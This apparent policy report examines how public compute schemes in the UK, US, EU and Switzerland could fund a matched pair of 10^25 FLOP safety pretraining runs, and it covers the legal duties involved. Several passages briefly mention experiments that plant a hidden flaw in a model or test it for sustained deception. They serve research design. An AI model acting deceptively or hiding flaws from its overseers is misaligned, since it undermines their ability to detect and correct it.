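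If UKRI didn't treat a safety non-profit as a research organisation, the non-profit couldn't propose fundamental research and would have to pay for part of the project itself. For a small organisation doing industrial research, the compute can be at most 70% of the project's total cost. At the £4.70 per GPU-hour implied by the government's valuation of its awards to start-ups, 1.4 million hours are worth about £6.6 million, so the organisation would have to spend about £2.8 million of its own money on eligible costs such as software development. Universities are exempt from this cost-sharing rule.

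UKRI also reserves the right to pause a project's access when urgent national work needs the machine, and it applies usage quotas throughout the project. Spread evenly over a year, 1.4 million hours would keep 160 GPUs running continuously. A run that uses thousands of GPUs at once would need an exception to that pattern of even use as well as a larger award.

The government has a separate route for companies. Start-ups can apply for up to 1 million GPU-hours, an offer meant for a small number of strategically significant firms (Sovereign AI, *Procurement*). One of them, Cosine, received 500,000 hours to train a coding model (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). The programme's venture arm also secured an option to take part in Cosine's next funding round. A team whose product is a comparison between two models would probably have no equivalent to offer.

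Demand for this route far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours, or 1.4 times what Isambard-AI can deliver in a year. The average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours, and a pair of training runs at 10^25 FLOP would need roughly a hundred times that.

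### NAIRR's short form and missing ceiling

The American pool is much easier to apply to. A NAIRR research proposal is at most three pages long, and Dahan and colleagues report that two or more reviewers assess proposals about once a month. Applicants hear within three months, after the providers' committee has matched the successful projects to machines. Successful applicants can start one to three weeks later and must finish within twelve months.

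Applicants must work through an eligible organisation based in the US, but most users need not be American citizens. Universities, non-profits, government agencies and small companies with federal grants qualify. The pilot provides no money, so teams need their own funding for salaries.

NAIRR is the scheme most open to safety research. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot made safe, secure and trustworthy AI its top priority and sought work on whether AI systems meet safety guarantees. The current focus areas still include making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy.

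An older page, the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, sets no upper limit on requests, and the January 2026 rules that Dahan and colleagues present don't mention one either. In practice, the machines set the limit. If a project asks for more than its chosen machine has free, the pilot moves it to others that can meet the need as far as possible, and the committee can cut the amount. Vista is the largest H100-class machine on the January list. As a calculation, for one project with all of Vista for a full year:

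- GPU-hours: 608 × 8,760 = 5.3 million
- training: 5.3 million × 0.7 × 10^18 = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 37% of a 10^25 run

No committee would give one team the whole machine, and known awards are much smaller. For example, David Baker's protein design group at the University of Washington received 5,000 hours on a Texas system, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

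Reviewers also look for evidence that the team can use what it asks for. Dahan and colleagues list failure to show experience at a similar scale as a common reason for weak proposals. Newcomers can run tests and measure speeds with a Start-Up award, which lasts up to three months on one machine and needs only a one-page description. That would help a team planning a run on a few dozen GPUs, but it wouldn't provide experience with thousands.

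NAIRR's Deep Partnerships may offer larger allocations. They let selected teams work closely with a particular provider, on terms that vary by provider. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post by a company that sells grant-finding software, describes one such partnership that gives teams access to thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 GPUs at the facility that runs Horizon, the new Texas machine. If that is right, the compute could be substantial. At 20% of peak, 2,000 of Horizon's GPUs would deliver about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, most of what one arm needs. But a vendor's blog is weak evidence, and the post doesn't mention how long a team can keep the GPUs.

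NAIRR requires projects to make their research products openly available. This usually suits safety researchers, since other researchers can use a published model as a control. It could be a problem for an experiment that filters dangerous knowledge out of training data, because the unfiltered control would be more hazardous to release than the filtered model, and the hazard would grow with its size.

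### The Energy Department's hard caps

The US Energy Department publishes exact request limits for one of its two big competitions, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which awards time for a year. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limits each project to 2.0 million node-hours on Frontier and 2.0 million on Aurora. That is a tenth of ALCC's 20 million node-hours on Frontier and an eighth of its 16 million on Aurora. The department says the cap is meant to share the hours fairly, and it doesn't review preliminary proposals that ask for more.

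A node-hour here is worth much more than a GPU-hour, since a Frontier node has four GPUs and an Aurora node has six. As a calculation, assuming that training runs at 20% of the dense 16-bit peak:

- Frontier: 4 × 3.9 × 10^14 × 0.2 × 3,600 = 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per node-hour, so the cap is worth 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- Aurora: 6 × 8.4 × 10^14 × 0.2 × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per node-hour, so the cap is worth 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP

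If Aurora's Intel chips reached only 10% of peak, its cap would allow 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Either way, it is the largest allocation an outside team can apply for, covering between 36% and 73% of a 10^25 FLOP run. A team that won the maximum on both machines couldn't combine them into one run. Putting one arm of an experiment on each machine wouldn't help, because neither award is large enough for a full arm and the two arms would differ in their chips and software.

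The department awards most of the time on its largest open machines through the other competition, INCITE. Researchers anywhere can apply, and projects can run for up to three years. A 10^25 run on Aurora would need about 2.8 million node-hours at 20% of peak, or 5.5 million at 10%. An INCITE award would therefore have to exceed the ALCC cap by between 40% and 175% to cover one arm.

Large AI models are an accepted use of both programmes' machines if they serve science. ORNL's *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards* describes foundation models, large models meant to be adapted to many tasks, that Oak Ridge researchers are building to speed up discovery in several fields. A safety team would want the same kind of computation for a different kind of question. To compete with fusion or climate projects, it would need to convince reviewers that studying how training data shapes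 a chatbot's behaviour is equally important science.

### EuroHPC and the EUROPA award

Scientists, public bodies and companies anywhere in Europe can apply for time on the EU's shared supercomputers through regular access calls (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The biggest awards for AI have come from one-off competitions. The first was the Large AI Grand Challenge, which the European Commission launched in November 2023. According to LUMI, four start-ups were chosen from 94 proposals and shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours, to use within a year on LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy.

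These chips were older, so each hour provided less compute than an hour on a newer chip. At 20% of peak, a LUMI GPU delivers about 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP an hour and a Leonardo GPU slightly less. All 8 million hours would provide roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. An equal quarter of that would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of a 10^25 FLOP run.

The second competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, had only one winner. In European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the Commission offered up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing capacity for one year, in return for a model on the scale of at least 400 billion parameters that could outperform the state of the art. The conditions were strict. CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from the Italian centre that hosts Leonardo, lists them:

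- a private company must lead, though universities may join its consortium
- the industrial participants must be established in the EU and controlled from there
- the applicants must already have developed models with more than 100 billion parameters, and have expertise in every official EU language
- the winner must publish the model's weights and architecture

The third condition alone would exclude nearly every academic group. Even if Switzerland had been in the EU, the condition would have excluded the Apertus team, whose largest model has 70 billion parameters.

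On June 19, the Commission announced that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The announcement came four months after the launch and about a month later than planned. Domyn had the required record, having already built models with 263 and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. The consortium also includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation.

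The Commission and the company both express the award as a percentage, never in GPU-hours. Domyn (2026) calls it one of the largest allocations of AI computing that the EU has ever granted. JUPITER is the biggest machine in the network for this purpose, so it gives a floor. As a calculation:

- GPU-hours: 23,536 × 8,760 × 2.5% = 5.2 million
- training: 5.2 million × 0.7 × 10^18 = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 36% of a 10^25 run

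Adding LUMI, which has about a fifth of JUPITER's 16-bit speed, brings the total to 4.3 × 10^24. A 2.5% share would reach 10^25 only if the whole network had 2.8 times JUPITER's capacity. The network might get there in 2027 if LUMI-AI arrives on time with about twice JUPITER's speed, but only if the Commission counts a machine that opened after the award.

EUROPA expects to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news article *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). Training a dense model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about twelve times the JUPITER estimate of the award. The award would be enough to train a model with 40 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens. That is 8% of the 500 billion parameters, a larger fraction than in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a mixture-of-experts model of the planned size can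 fit within the award. The Commission encouraged that design from the start.

The consortium may not depend on the public hours. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026) mentions that EUROPA can also use Domyn's cluster of 5,760 Blackwell chips. If those chips matched Horizon's GPUs and trained for a full year, they would deliver about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, some 25 times the JUPITER estimate of the award. Domyn says it is still building a large supercomputer, so it's unclear how much of this capacity will be ready for EUROPA.

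The visible progress so far is a much smaller model. According to 葉, Domyn released the 4-billion-parameter Domyn Edge on October 20 after training it on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train Apertus 70B.

### Getting onto JUPITER

Projects that win compute hours can still have trouble using them. *Red tape and complex funding model leave Germany's Jupiter supercomputer underused* (TechCentral.ie, July 2026) relayed a report by the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that companies had been unable to use JUPITER for several months after it opened. Approval procedures and tendering took a long time. Lawyers had only recently settled the rules for commercial use, and the operator was still working out a non-profit price.

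Part of the trouble was that the machine's public funders disagreed about who should pay the high cost of training large models. The cooling, power supply and processors also had technical faults, and Germany has too few GPU specialists.

The article gives no figure for how busy JUPITER is to support its headline's claim that the machine is "underused." Most of the complaints it reports come from industry. Scientists had submitted applications for more than 120 projects by June, so they do seem interested in using it. The article therefore doesn't establish that JUPITER has months of idle time available for a safety experiment.

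EU state-aid rules limit commercial use to 20% of JUPITER's annual capacity, which gives research priority for the rest. That 20% is 41 million GPU-hours a year, enough for a matched pair of 10^25 FLOP training runs with overhead, so even a company-led project of that size wouldn't reach the limit by itself.

The application route also mattered. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company and one of the four start-ups that won time in 2024, got onto JUPITER through the EU's channels while German start-ups were stuck in the national ones. A team with partners in several countries would do well to try the European route first.

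### Switzerland's block of hours

Apertus got its compute through the Swiss AI Initiative, a continuous programme led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, rather than through a call with a ceiling on awards. The national computing centre CSCS gave the initiative more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps. According to EPFL's announcement of *Apertus*, these hours supported the language model and research into models for particular fields, with further funding from the body that oversees the two universities and from the telecoms company Swisscom.

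At the yield per hour on Alps, 10 million hours provide 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 70% of a 10^25 FLOP run. The Apertus 1.5 project later received 9 million hours. The initiative still had to choose which models to build, but the team didn't have to win a separate national competition for each run, and it could plan the next model while debugging the last one. As a partner in the project, CSCS also had a reason to assign engineers to the work and keep them there.

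Under this arrangement, a scientist outside the initiative couldn't apply for those hours, and a foreign safety group would probably need a Swiss partner to get any of them.

### What the largest awards have in common

The table converts the largest awards and ceilings to training compute. The last column gives the size of each arm if a team used the whole award on a matched pair, assuming 25% overhead.

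| Scheme | Largest award or cap | Training FLOP | Share of a 10^25 run | FLOP per arm of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI (UK start-ups) | 1 million GPU-hours | 0.7 × 10^24 | 7% | 0.3 × 10^24 |
| AI Open Access (UK) | 1.4 million GPU-hours | 1.0 × 10^24 | 10% | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| ALCC, Frontier | 2.0 million node-hours | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | 0.9 × 10^24 |
| NAIRR, all of Vista for a year | no stated cap | 3.7 × 10^24 | 37% | 1.5 × 10^24 |
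| Frontier AI Grand Challenge, JUPITER only | 2.5% of capacity | 3.6 × 10^24 | 36% | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| ALCC, Aurora | 2.0 million node-hours | 3.6–7.3 × 10^24 | 36–73% | 1.5–2.9 × 10^24 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | over 10 million GPU-hours | 7 × 10^24 | 70% | 2.8 × 10^24 |

Even the modest British ceiling would cover a pair of runs about 17 times the size of the existing 6.9-billion-parameter experiments. The Aurora cap and the EUROPA award could each cover two runs the size of Trinity Large, which took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under today's rules, a team that wins a maximum award can therefore go well beyond the published experiments.

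The competitive ceilings are also similar as shares of a machine. The UK's 1.4 million hours are 2.9% of what Isambard-AI can deliver in a year. The ALCC caps come to 2.4% of a year on Frontier and 2.1% on Aurora, and the EU offers up to 2.5% of its network. Funders who must satisfy hundreds of applicants seem to have settled on similar limits for one project without coordinating. Switzerland's block is more than a tenth of a year on Alps, though the initiative may have spread it over a longer period.

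A single arm at 10^25 FLOP needs more than 2.5% of a year on each of these machines, even Aurora, where it takes 3% to 6%. A machine would need about 65,000 GH200s, nearly three times as many as JUPITER has, to complete the arm in 2.5% of a year.

The awards that come closest to frontier scale, in Switzerland and the EU, also went to teams that had promised to release a model to the public. People can use such a model, and governments can announce it as a result of their funding. A control arm would have doubled the compute hours and produced a second model that few people outside the research team would want.

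## Allocation rules that would fund a pair of runs

A matched pair with 10^25 FLOP in each arm would take about 36 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, and no competitive scheme with a published ceiling offers enough time for even one arm. Seven changes to the way governments award computing time would make such a pair possible. They are inferred from the obstacles a team would meet rather than taken from any funder's policy, although several schemes already follow one or two of them. A run of this size would also reach the threshold for the EU's rules on the most capable AI models, so the team would need to plan for legal duties.

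### One award for both arms

The US Energy Department doesn't review requests above its cap in the ALCC, its yearly competition for supercomputer time. A call for proposals for a pair of pretraining runs therefore needs a cap calculated from the computing time both runs require, plus 25% for supporting work.

The DOE Office of Science already lets one project request a larger share of ALCC hours on smaller machines. The limit is 10% on Frontier, but 20% on Polaris and 24% on the GPU part of Perlmutter, which are both older and smaller. Those percentages apply only to the hours in that competition, whereas the pair of runs would take 17% of everything JUPITER can deliver in a year, so it would still be an unusually large award.

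A higher ceiling on allocations doesn't protect the control arm. Committees often grant less time than a team requests, and a team that has to halve its hours will be tempted to drop the control because it produces nothing new to show. The funder should therefore award both arms or neither, and any cut should shrink both equally. With half the hours (18 million), a team could still train two arms of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, each using about as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The published rules of the British, American and EU schemes don't mention control arms, so this rule would be new to all of them.

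Climate and medical researchers would lose computing time to the pair of runs. If JUPITER's operators divided a year evenly among the 120 or so projects that had applied by June 2026, the pair would displace about 20 of them. On Isambard-AI it would displace hundreds, which is a good reason to run it only on the largest machines. Spreading the award over two years would halve the yearly share on JUPITER, but other scientists would lose the same total time. A government could rent cloud GPUs for some of the displaced projects, since a job on a few dozen GPUs is much easier to move than one on 4,096. The funder would still have to judge whether the experiment is worth the remaining loss to other research.

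A large project can also disrupt other users in ways that its GPU-hours don't show. Coles and colleagues report that converting the Apertus text into tokens took only about 60 node-hours in its best configuration, but it loaded the shared file system enough to cause problems for other users. Large-scale web crawling from inside the centre, partly to check which sites had opted out, also triggered alerts at outside internet providers because it looked like an attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists in other fields would have lost access to services they needed. Applicants should have to include a plan for storage and network traffic.

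### Reserved GPUs and engineers

Two arms of 4,096 GPUs each would need 145 days at the yield Alps delivered. An ordinary queue can't provide that, because it limits how long each job may run and schedules other users' jobs in between. The second rule a team would need is therefore one that reserves a block of nodes for the whole period, with enough storage for the training data. The Apertus training text took up 63 terabytes, and two arms trained on different data could need nearly twice that.

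The reservation can be flexible. CSCS divides Alps into separate platforms, and its engineers can move nodes between them by relabelling and reconfiguring the nodes. They did this by hand during the Apertus campaign, adding GPUs to meet a release deadline and keeping a minimum number for the project when other urgent work took most of the machine. A similar arrangement could work for a matched pair of runs if the centre guaranteed a minimum and took nodes equally from both arms. Switzerland is the clearest example of a country that already reserves time this way.

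The centre also needs engineers whose job is to keep the run going. Of the 23 people who wrote the account of the Apertus campaign, 12 work at CSCS and four at Nvidia or HPE. This gives a rough idea of the number of people involved, but not the hours they worked. The core of the campaign lasted about eight months. Even a routine task, building one software image for the later reinforcement-learning stage, took 8 to 10 hours.

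Paying for this help would cost little compared with the machine time. As a calculation, with the staffing and salary figures assumed:

- six engineers for 18 months at €150,000 a year each: €1.35 million
- GPU-hours for the bare pair at the Alps yield of 0.7 × 10^18 FLOP: 28.6 million
- GPU-hours if the engineers reduced lost time from a third to 10%, raising the yield to about 1.0 × 10^18: 20 million
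- saving: 8.6 million GPU-hours, or about $26 million at $3 an hour

If the engineers achieved even a tenth of that saving, it would cover their cost. The NAIRR Pilot made a start by asking applicants in its first call whether help from a provider's staff would be essential, helpful or unnecessary. NSF is paying for a NAIRR operations centre that will support users but won't run the machines, so the centre that hosts the run would have to employ the engineers.

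The pair of runs could instead use a commercial cloud, where large clusters are built for this kind of work and the runs would not delay other research such as climate modeling. At $3 an hour, the pair would cost about $107 million, roughly twice the bare cost of producing the same hours on a public machine. A funder with that much money should probably rent, and most of the rules here would still apply to the award. But governments often have machines and no comparable budget for cloud time, so their choice is between using public hours and not running the experiment.

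### Who may lead the project

The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EUROPA won, required a company to lead each bid. That made sense because the European Commission wanted models that public authorities, scientists and businesses could use, especially in manufacturing, healthcare and autonomous systems. A matched pair of runs is meant for comparison, and a company that sells AI models would have a commercial interest in the result.

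Universities, public research institutes and non-profits should be able to lead projects, with companies as partners. NAIRR and the Energy Department's INCITE programme already allow this. So does the UK, though it may ask non-profits to share the costs.

Reviewers would still need evidence that a small group could manage thousands of GPUs. A series of smaller paired runs, completed on the same machine with the same software, would be better evidence of this than the track record with very large models that the EU challenge required.

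### Small pairs before the large one

A funder would take a considerable risk by committing 36 million GPU-hours based only on a written proposal, so it could release the time in two parts. The team would first train pairs of small runs at increasing sizes, and an outside panel would then decide whether to fund the large pair. The panel should fix its criteria before the small runs start, so that a team that has already spent a year on the project can't argue for easier ones.

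The large pair must be able to detect an effect despite chance differences between runs. A measured difference is significant above about 2.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one arm's score between runs. But if the true difference is 2.8σ, the measured difference will fall below that threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about (1.96 + 0.84) × √2 × σ, or 4σ. That is 8 points if σ is 2 points and 20 points if σ is 5.

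The panel also needs a reason to think that size matters. It could check whether the small pairs support two reasonable predictions for 10^25 FLOP that differ by at least 4σ, for example that the effect keeps growing with size or that it levels off. If every reasonable extrapolation gives roughly the same answer, the large pair would add little. This test is the best reply to the objection that smaller pairs are enough. Sometimes they will be, and then the funder keeps the remaining hours.

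Some behaviours, such as sustained deception, may not appear in any of the small models, in which case the panel can't ask the team to show them in the small control arms. It could instead ask for evidence that the test detects the behaviour in an existing open model about as capable as the planned one, which would at least show that the large control might exhibit it.

Staged funding already exists, but current schemes rarely tie it to a scientific result. NSF will review the NAIRR operations centre after 24 months and then agree further milestones with it. Projects qualify for extra UKRI hours when they have nearly used up their first award, regardless of whether the experiment is working.

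### Releasing a deliberately less safe model

NAIRR time and the EU challenge both require recipients to publish, which suits most research. The requirement is a problem for an experiment in which one model is trained on documents about AIs behaving badly, or is given a hidden flaw to see whether later training removes it.

The funder should ask the team to publish the methods, analysis and scores for both arms promptly, but let it delay or restrict release of the more dangerous arm's weights. Vetted researchers could use those weights at the computing centre, and a panel could review the restriction after, say, two years. The NAIRR Pilot's first call is a partial precedent. It let researchers with commercially valuable inventions ask the machines' providers for different terms, but had no similar exception for hazardous models.

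Some control arms would not need this protection. In a filtering experiment, the unfiltered control is an ordinary model, and people can already download stronger ones. Withholding it would make the result harder to check and leave later teams without a control, with little gain in safety unless the model can provide information that comparable open models can't.

### The EU's rules at 10^25 FLOP

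Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. Systemic risk means risk that could affect the public or the EU market on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must test the model (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft. The provider must also document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

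Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes models built and used only for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. A team that trains a pair of models, studies them and keeps both sets of weights to itself therefore has a good case that the Act's duties don't apply.

Publishing the weights changes this, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the first upload of a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. The legal definition covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, so a university that uploads a research model might fall outside it. The Commission says such cases need individual assessment, and its guidelines aren't binding on the courts. A careful team that plans to publish would assume that the duties apply.

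The Commission also expects providers to estimate their training compute before the large pretraining run begins and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to exceed the compute threshold. A team would therefore have to decide whether to release the control, and notify the Commission if so, before it knew how the experiment would turn out.

The Apertus team counted about 7% more FLOP than the rule of thumb gives, so an arm planned at 10^25 by that rule would use about 1.07 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold. Planning each arm at 9 × 10^24 would give 9.6 × 10^24 by the fuller count and leave a little room for light post-training. Each arm would be a tenth smaller and would avoid the presumption, although the Commission could still designate the model on other grounds.

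The Commission's method of counting compute also helps experimenters. It includes everything that contributes to one model's capabilities, so there is no reason to add the two arms together. It excludes evaluation and exploratory runs done only to inform the researchers, so the small pairs should not count either. But if both arms branch from one checkpoint, the shared training counts towards each.

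A team whose training run exceeds the Act's compute threshold can argue that its model presents no systemic risk. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says this standard will rise as models improve. The argument would be strong for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2027, which would probably be well behind the best commercial systems. However, the provider must prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission considers it.

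The Commission normally treats a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, so a team that published one of its 10^24 FLOP models might still have to meet the basic documentation and copyright rules. A free and open-source licence removes some of the documentation duties for models below 10^25 FLOP, but a research-only licence doesn't qualify.

### Who would carry the duties

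The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A computing centre that supplies only machine time does neither. When a consortium produces a model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, so the provider's duties would normally fall on the university or non-profit leading the project. They could fall on the centre if it coordinated the project or released the model under its own name.

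The lead organisation can't meet all the duties alone, because it must protect the hardware as well as the model, and the centre controls the buildings, network and user accounts. The two should agree in writing who secures the saved copies of the model, who reports an incident and who pays if the Commission imposes a fine. A small non-profit might be unable to accept that risk without a university as coordinator.

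These rules don't depend on where the machine is. A team that trains a model in Britain or Switzerland and releases it in the EU has the same duties as one that trains it in Germany.

### US state laws at 10^26 FLOP

American state laws start at higher compute levels, so a pair of runs with 10^25 FLOP each would be well below them. California's law, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a pretraining run of exactly 10^26 would exceed the threshold once post-training began.

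A developer above that threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The revenue threshold is meant for large companies, but the law doesn't exempt universities, and some large universities with hospitals exceed it. It is unclear whether a court would apply these requirements to them.

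Two details of the California law help safety experiments. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a team could share a restricted arm with vetted researchers without publishing a transparency report. Developers also don't have to report an incident if a model deceives them during a test designed to provoke deception.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same thresholds. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* identifies the treatment of universities as a main difference from California's law. New York's exception covers academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and the Empire AI consortium, through which universities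 in the state share computing (New York State Senate, *Section 1426*, 2026). It doesn't list safety non-profits or universities from other states.

Illinois has passed a similar law with the same two thresholds and starting date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law could matter for public computing because Argonne, which hosts Aurora and plans to host Solstice, is in Illinois. A team hoping to run 10^26 FLOP there would need legal advice on whether the state law covers research on a federal laboratory's machine.

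All these duties fall on the person or organisation that trains the model. As in Europe, that is probably the research team's institution, though a centre whose own staff designed and started the run might find it harder to argue that it was only the host.

### Proposals for public safety compute

The closest existing model for a safety call is the NAIRR Pilot's first call, which gave priority to trustworthy AI. Researchers in medicine or environmental science could still apply, but reviewers might consider their proposals second. The call shows that a government can put safety research first on shared machines, but it was designed for small projects that had to finish within six months.

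California's SB 53 sets up a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster, preferably at the University of California. The plan should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", and the cluster must have staff to operate it and help its users. The consortium must report by January 1, 2027, on costs, possible funding and how the state should choose projects. But this part of the law takes effect only if the state provides money for it.

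CalCompute would serve research in general and wouldn't reserve time for safety. Its planners could still include some of these rules from the start, which is easier than changing the rules of a machine that thousands of scientists already use. A pair of runs at 10^25 FLOP would need a cluster of several thousand recent GPUs, and the law doesn't set CalCompute's size.

### A draft call for JUPITER

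This illustrative draft applies the seven rules to one pair of runs on JUPITER and does not describe an existing programme. The GPU-hours come from the Alps yield, and the time limits and decision criteria are judgements that a funder could change.

The funder will award one project 41 million GPU-hours over 18 months, about 13% of what JUPITER can deliver in that time. A university, public research institute or non-profit must lead it. The application must name one change to the pretraining data and the main test of its effect, and explain why a smaller model might give a different result.

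| Stage | Months | GPU-hours | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pairs | 1–6 | 5.1 million | one pair at each of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP per arm, ten further pairs at 6.9 billion parameters, and a one-week trial on 4,096 GPUs |
| Decision | 7 | none | an outside panel applies the criteria below |
| Large pair | 8–13 | 28.6 million | two arms of up to 10^25 FLOP, on 4,096 GPUs each |
| Tests and report | 14–18 | 7.1 million | identical post-training, evaluation and a reserve for discarded runs |

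The panel will fund the large pair if:

- the small pairs leave at least two reasonable predictions for 10^25 that differ by 4σ or more
- the main test detects the behaviour in an existing open model of similar capability
- the one-week trial yields at least 0.5 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, including time lost to restarts
- the team has named the organisation responsible for legal duties and agreed a security plan with the centre

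If the trial yields less than 0.7 × 10^18, the panel will shrink both arms by the same proportion. At 0.5 × 10^18, the budget covers two arms of about 7 × 10^24. If the project fails any of the four criteria, the remaining 35.7 million GPU-hours go back to other users.

The intervention arm will start two weeks after the control, and only if the control's speed and training error are within limits the team set in advance. Stopping at that point would waste about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The centre will provide six engineers for the whole project.

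The team must deliver:

- an analysis plan, before the large pair starts
- the code, training logs and scores for every arm, including small pairs that showed no effect
- the weights of the safer arm, and of the other arm unless the panel restricts them
- a report within 18 months, whatever the result

The one-week trial should be long enough to measure restarts. During the second Apertus campaign, training of the larger model stopped about once every seven hours, and at that rate a week would include about 24 stops. The trial might still miss rarer faults, such as those that follow a system upgrade.

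If choosing the winner took four months, as it did for EUROPA, the results would arrive about 22 months after the call opened. By then, the largest commercial runs would be about 19 times bigger if they continued to grow fivefold a year. To avoid part of this delay, the call should let the team settle its recipe at month 7 instead of in the application, just as the Apertus researchers were able to keep developing their methods until each phase began. The recipe could then be about a year old when the results arrive.

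The results would describe a model weaker than the industry's best, and they would lose much of their value if companies had changed how they pretrain models in the meantime. But the 6.9-billion-parameter experiments were far behind the frontier when published, and they are still the main evidence on whether filtering and added documents work. The control would stay useful for longer than the first result, because a team with a new question could reuse it and train only one more arm, using about 14 million GPU-hours instead of 29 million.
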